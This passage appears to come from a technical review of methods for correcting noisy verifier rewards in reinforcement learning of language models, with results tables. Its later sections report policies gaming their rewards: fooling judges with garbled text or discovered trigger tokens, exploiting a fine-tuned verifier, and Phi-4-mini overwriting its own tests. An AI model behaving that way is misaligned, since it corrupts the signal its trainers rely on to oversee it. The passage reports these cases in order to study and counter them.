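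A variance can't be negative, so El Mansouri and colleagues replace Z with a small positive floor when it falls too low. With a floor of 0.01, the single unrewarded response in the last row would get an advantage of −12.5. When all eight responses are correct and ρ− is 0.2, the verifier rejects exactly one of them in 34% of groups, and that one false negative can produce a very large update against a correct response.

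Z also assumes that flips within a group are independent. If they tend to occur together, as the correlation Xin measured suggests, a group's rewards vary less than the formula predicts. Z then subtracts too much, and the advantages come out too large. The correction for Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate a variance.

### Accuracy with and without the correction

In the full method, El Mansouri and colleagues first estimate ρ+ and ρ− on the 20% of training problems that they set aside. They then train on the remaining problems with corrected rewards, using one pair of rates for all prompts. For Dr. GRPO, an error in the estimate only changes the size of the updates. If the true J is 0.59 and its estimate is off by 0.108, the most their bound allows, the updates are at most 16% too small or 23% too large.

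The first test of the method used artificial reward flips at known rates. Each cell in the table gives the final accuracy of Dr. GRPO without and with the correction.

| Policy and test | Accurate rewards | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 48.4 → 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 60.1 → 70.6 | 59.8 → 71.0 | 53.0 → 68.5 | 50.2 → 54.7 | 35.0 → 38.5 |
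| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | | 39.7 → 43.3 | | 34.2 → 39.1 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | | 51.0 → 51.7 | | 52.6 → 53.0 | |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | | 39.5 → 45.2 | | 24.9 → 31.6 | |

The correction helped in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.5 and 15.5 points. The corrected policy usually still scored below the one trained on accurate rewards, and far below it at J = 0.1. Only the smaller Llama model beat its own run on accurate rewards, by 3 to 5 points at three noise levels.

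The second test used the three reward models from their audit. The first four rows are for GSM8K, and the last two are for APPS, a set of programming problems.

| Policy | Reward model | J | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 63.98% | 68.50% |
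| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.55% | 8.68% |

The largest gain, 6.7 points, came in the weakest mathematics run. Changing the reward model would have improved the score more. Without any correction, Llama-3.2-1B scored 11.5 points higher with Llama3.1-8B-ORM than with AceMath-7B-RM, even though AceMath-7B-RM has the higher J. Qwen3-0.6B also did better with Llama3.1-8B-ORM. This wrong ranking by J is unsurprising, because J was calculated from artificially damaged solutions and a reward model repeats its errors. On code, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points, and the second is well within sampling error for a test of 3,765 problems.

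### Why should rescaling help?

For Dr. GRPO, the correction subtracts a constant that the group mean removes anyway, then divides every advantage by J. Writing g for the gradient from the noisy rewards, the corrected update is

(1/J) g − β∇KL = (1/J)(g − Jβ∇KL)

Under plain gradient descent, a trainer would get exactly the same update by leaving the rewards alone, dividing the learning rate by J and multiplying the KL strength β by J. At J = 0.7, the learning rate would be 43% higher and β would be 0.007 instead of 0.01. Such a small change seems unlikely to produce a ten-point gain.

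The actual training setup makes the gains more puzzling. El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, which cancels most of any constant factor in the gradient. The weaker penalty remains as an explanation, but the two-response model predicts that a β this small barely lowers a policy's performance on problems it can already sometimes solve.

A more promising candidate is the limit on gradient length, which cuts any gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1. Dividing the advantages by J pushes more gradients over this limit, so batches with unusually large gradients count for less in Adam's running averages. This could matter here because the runs had no ratio clipping and weighted each response by the probability ratio of the whole sequence, which can become very large.

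The 50-step clipping test on Llama-3.2-1B also included corrected runs, and their results support the idea that instability was part of the problem. The table compares the correction with PPO's usual ratio clipping.

| ρ+ | ρ− | Neither | Correction only | Clipping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 51.3% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 47.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 41.8% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 56.2% |

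Clipping, which uses no information about error rates, helped about as much as the correction. Adding the correction to clipping still gained 4 to 8 points, so El Mansouri and colleagues are right that clipping alone doesn't explain the gains. With tighter clipping limits, however, the correction changed accuracy by only +1.1, +0.8 and −1.2 points.

Random variation between runs is probably also larger than the tables suggest, since every setting used a single fixed seed. Three GRPO experiments on Qwen3-0.6B give a rough idea of its size because they include a version with corrected rewards and GRPO's usual normalisation. By the paper's algebra, this version is the same algorithm as GRPO without correction.

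| Rewards | No correction | Correction, usual divisor | Correction, √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1 | 75.73% | 75.44% | 77.88% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

In the second row, two runs that should be equivalent ended 3.7 points apart. El Mansouri and colleagues take this drop as evidence that correcting the mean without the variance does harm, but their algebra rules that out, so the difference is better read as noise. It is larger than any of the three gains from using √Z, which range from 2.2 to 2.8 points.

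The corrected run did better in 33 of the 34 Dr. GRPO comparisons, which chance alone can't explain. Dividing the advantages by J clearly helped in this training setup, but it is much less clear that it helped by undoing the noise. At J = 0.8, it made Llama-3.2-1B's advantages only 25% larger, yet accuracy rose by 10.4 points and passed that of the run on accurate rewards. If the setup is that sensitive to scale, larger advantages might have improved training on accurate rewards too.

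Three control runs, each repeated with several seeds, would settle most of this: accurate rewards with the same multiplier, noisy rewards with a retuned learning rate and β, and noisy rewards trained for 1/J times as many steps. The third would test Rad and colleagues' prediction that random flips only slow learning. Until someone does these runs, a practitioner using Dr. GRPO can reasonably treat the correction as one more setting to tune.

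### The forward correction

A second approach avoids ρ+, which is often the harder rate to estimate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose both a backward correction and a forward one, known as PGFC, which reweights the terms of the policy gradient using only the false-negative rate. Weights with this property follow from the error model. Give each rewarded response a weight of ρ− and each unrewarded one a weight of −(1 − ρ−). A correct response then has an average weight of

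(1 − ρ−)ρ− − ρ−(1 − ρ−) = 0

and a wrong one has

ρ+ρ− − (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) = −J

The average weight is therefore J(r* − 1). The constant −J does not change the expected gradient, so the result is J times the clean gradient. With ρ− = 0.2, accepted responses get a weight of +0.2 and rejected responses get −0.8, so most of the learning comes from pushing down rejected responses. The weights never exceed 1 in size, whereas the backward correction's values grow without bound as J approaches zero. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

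These weights equal r̃ − (1 − ρ−), the observed reward minus a constant baseline. On average, they therefore give the same gradient as the uncorrected reward, which already points in the right direction when J is positive. The baseline suits a policy that is usually right, because the average observed reward is then close to 1 − ρ−. For a policy that is right 10% of the time, with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, the average squared weight is nearly four times what it would be with the group mean as the baseline, so the gradient is noisier.

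Subtracting the group mean after the correction would remove the constant and so cancel the whole correction. Gupta and Joshi note that this is why Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after group normalisation. Any practical benefit must therefore come from how the weights combine with GRPO's advantages, which the simple derivation doesn't cover.

To estimate ρ− during training, Cai and colleagues use what they call an appeal mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks about 10% of the responses that the rule checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 responses in a batch of 1,024 and rejects 624. The small model rechecks 62 of the rejected ones and finds 10 correct. That suggests about 101 wrongly rejected responses in all, so

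ρ− ≈ 101 / (400 + 101) = 0.20

The estimate assumes that the rule checker's acceptances are right and that the small model makes few mistakes. If the small model also accepted 5% of wrong responses, the estimate would rise to about 0.24.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it, when artificial false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it scored only 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than training on the rule checker's reward. In the same experiments, uncorrected noise reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, a drop that would not show up on mathematics benchmarks.

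The format result is encouraging because it shows that the method can help even when errors aren't random, although the method assumes they are. But Zhu and Kang showed that it failed on wrong reference answers, even with the true noise rates.

*When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) tests a noise-correction method under five kinds of error. The method's accuracy was 72.4% with symmetric errors, 72.0% when false negatives dominated, 71.8% when false positives dominated, 71.6% when errors depended on confidence and 71.3% when two verifiers made correlated errors. Breaking the method's assumptions therefore lowered its accuracy by about a point. A more selective method, RC-VAPO, was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate under all five, but it covered only 37% to 42% of cases, compared with 80% to 87% for the first method. The comparison doesn't include uncorrected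 training, so it's unclear how much either method improved accuracy.

*VRPO* (2026) doesn't need error rates. It trains a value model, the network that predicts rewards in PPO-style training, to filter out noise using a frozen language model's entropy and perplexity. It beat PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions, but it gives up GRPO's main saving, which is not needing a value model.

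### A second check on rejected responses

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so the obvious improvement is to have a language model recheck the responses they reject. The TinyV verifier by Xu and colleagues has 1.5 billion parameters and judges only those responses. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. In one comparison, the average rose from 51.8 to 54.5. The gains reached 10 points on HardVerify-Math, Xu and colleagues' benchmark of problems whose answers are hard to check.

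Unlike the forward correction, this changes the rewards of individual responses, so it can restore a learning signal to groups in which the rule checker rejected every correct answer. It also removes the need to drop problems whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues found that training only on problems with easily checked answers made models perform poorly on the rest.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar hybrid. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. When a rule checker rejected a response, they sent it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained as a verifier. On a sample of these rejected responses, the small model accepted half of the correct ones, and 30% of the responses it accepted were wrong.

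| Training verifier | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.6 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 41.0 |
| Rule checker | 80.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 | 15.3 | 55.0 |
| Rule checker, then small model | 82.4 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 20.4 | 57.3 |

The hybrid gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time, and further training didn't close the gap. On general science questions, where the rule checker found only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. These are the best checkpoints of single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

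The second verifier's own false positives decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose it accepts a share t of the correct responses it sees and a share f of the wrong ones. The combined verifier has

J_new = J + ρ−t − (1 − ρ+)f

For a rule checker with ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 0.1, a second verifier that recovers half of the false negatives raises J only if f, the fraction of wrong responses it accepts, is below 5%. At f = 1%, J rises from 0.90 to 0.94. The GRPO factor, Jσ/σ̃, rises from 0.56 to 0.69 on prompts that the policy solves 95% of the time. But on prompts that it solves 5% of the time, the factor falls from 0.95 to 0.88, because about four in five of the newly rewarded responses are wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported TinyV's false-positive rate, which this calculation requires.

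A more accurate verifier is not always a better reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model for verification, which raised its average recall on rejected responses from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. The policy then learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, whose reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgment around step 450. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the rule checker alone. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier called xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a rule checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

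*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives the rule checker a stronger role. It uses a reward model's graded scores but anchors them to the rule-based verdict, because language-model judges can give too much credit. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's o3 model gave credit for a partially correct set of solutions. Anchoring limits this leniency but keeps more of the rule checker's own mistakes.

### Making a judge harder to fool

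When the policy can trigger false positives, the trainer has to remove the trigger, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change which responses earn them. One way is to use a type of verifier that is harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues tested several models with simple patterns such as empty characters and garbled text. Generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, accepted these patterns in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative verifiers, which output a verdict directly, were much more robust, and Huang and colleagues found no exploitation in a training run that used one.

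Another way is to find the triggers first and train the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tested this using tokens found by searching a judge's own output distribution. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so it seems the judge should be retrained repeatedly during a long run. A different method, which trains the judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong, cut the false positive rate on known triggers to 0.1%, but its developers tested it only on fixed data.

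Process reward models are also easy to exploit when used as the main reward. In one study, using such a model only when every response in a group had failed avoided the problem. Most of these groups would otherwise produce no update, so a less reliable reward can do less harm there.

If the policy can overwrite its own tests, the trainer can penalise that behaviour directly. In another surveyed study, researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked this kind of cheating, and reduced the advantages of responses that scored high on it. Phi-4-mini's rate of cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its accuracy on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

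### Repairing labels and tests

Fixing the source has by far the best evidence when the reference answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang gained 5.7 to 12.1 points from corrected database queries, which took careful but limited work on 600 examples. One author proposed each correction, a second checked it independently, and a third settled the two remaining conflicts. Their GPT-5 Pro pipeline for mathematics could do part of such work, but it was built to find labels that were truly wrong, so it could safely discard doubtful examples. Anyone repairing a training set would need to guard more strictly against GPT-5 Pro's own mistakes.

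Yang and colleagues also use the policy to correct labels, replacing suspect ones during training with the policy's most common answer. This method improved average results by 3.6% to 3.9% at noise levels from 10% to 90%, for both active and inactive wrong labels. It relies on the early rise in majority accuracy on mislabelled prompts, so it would replace one wrong label with another where the policy's most common answer is a misconception.

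Training that relies on majority labels throughout benefits greatly from a little outside checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that accepts a majority answer only with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The method averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 from true labels. In another study, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

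Weak unit tests are easier to repair than wrong labels because a trainer can find the worst ones in advance. In one study, sampling 16 programs per task before training predicted where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the falsely rewarded programs. In another study, an automated loop that ran each repair in an isolated environment fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Stricter graders for agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task completion rate.

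Repairing tests doesn't always improve the policy. The false positives in the MBPP runs did little harm, and new tests can reject correct code. It makes sense to repair the suites whose gaps the policy is likely to find, and to run each new test on a known correct program before using it.

### Matching remedies to errors

Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together, so the table separates the three types of error. "Failed" includes methods that the algebra rules out, and "untested" means not tested in any published training run discussed here.

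| Error | Helped | Failed or did little | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips with known rates | Backward correction; PPO-style clipping; more responses per prompt, at high cost | Backward correction with GRPO's usual divisor | Retuned learning rate and KL strength as a substitute for the correction |
| Correct answers rejected because of format | Forward correction; TinyV; rule checker followed by a small model | A much more accurate classifier, which added only 0.8 points | Effect of TinyV's own false positives |
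| Reward-model errors, with scores converted to 0/1 | Backward correction on mathematics | Backward correction on code, with gains of 0.1 and 1.5 points | Correction with separate rates for each type of prompt |
| Wrong reference answers | Correcting the labels; replacing suspect labels with the majority answer | Forward correction; Dr. GRPO, DAPO, SAPO and TIS | Backward correction |
| Wrong majority labels | Lean proofs; true labels for targeted problems | True labels for random problems; larger groups when the policy's most common answer is wrong | Backward and forward corrections |
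| Unit tests with gaps that the policy doesn't exploit | Repairing the worst suites, which removes false rewards | Stricter tests as a way to raise accuracy elsewhere | Backward and forward corrections |
| Judge errors that the policy can trigger | Retraining the judge on discovered triggers; discriminative verifiers | Fine-tuning a generative verifier for accuracy | Backward and forward corrections; combining several judges |
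| A trigger phrase in a rule-based verifier | Using a true verifier on every second step | Using a true verifier on one step in ten, when the trigger causes collapse | Backward and forward corrections |
| Tests that the policy can overwrite | Penalising an internal sign of cheating, with partial success | Suppressing the same sign only when generating responses, which left 72% cheating | Backward and forward corrections |
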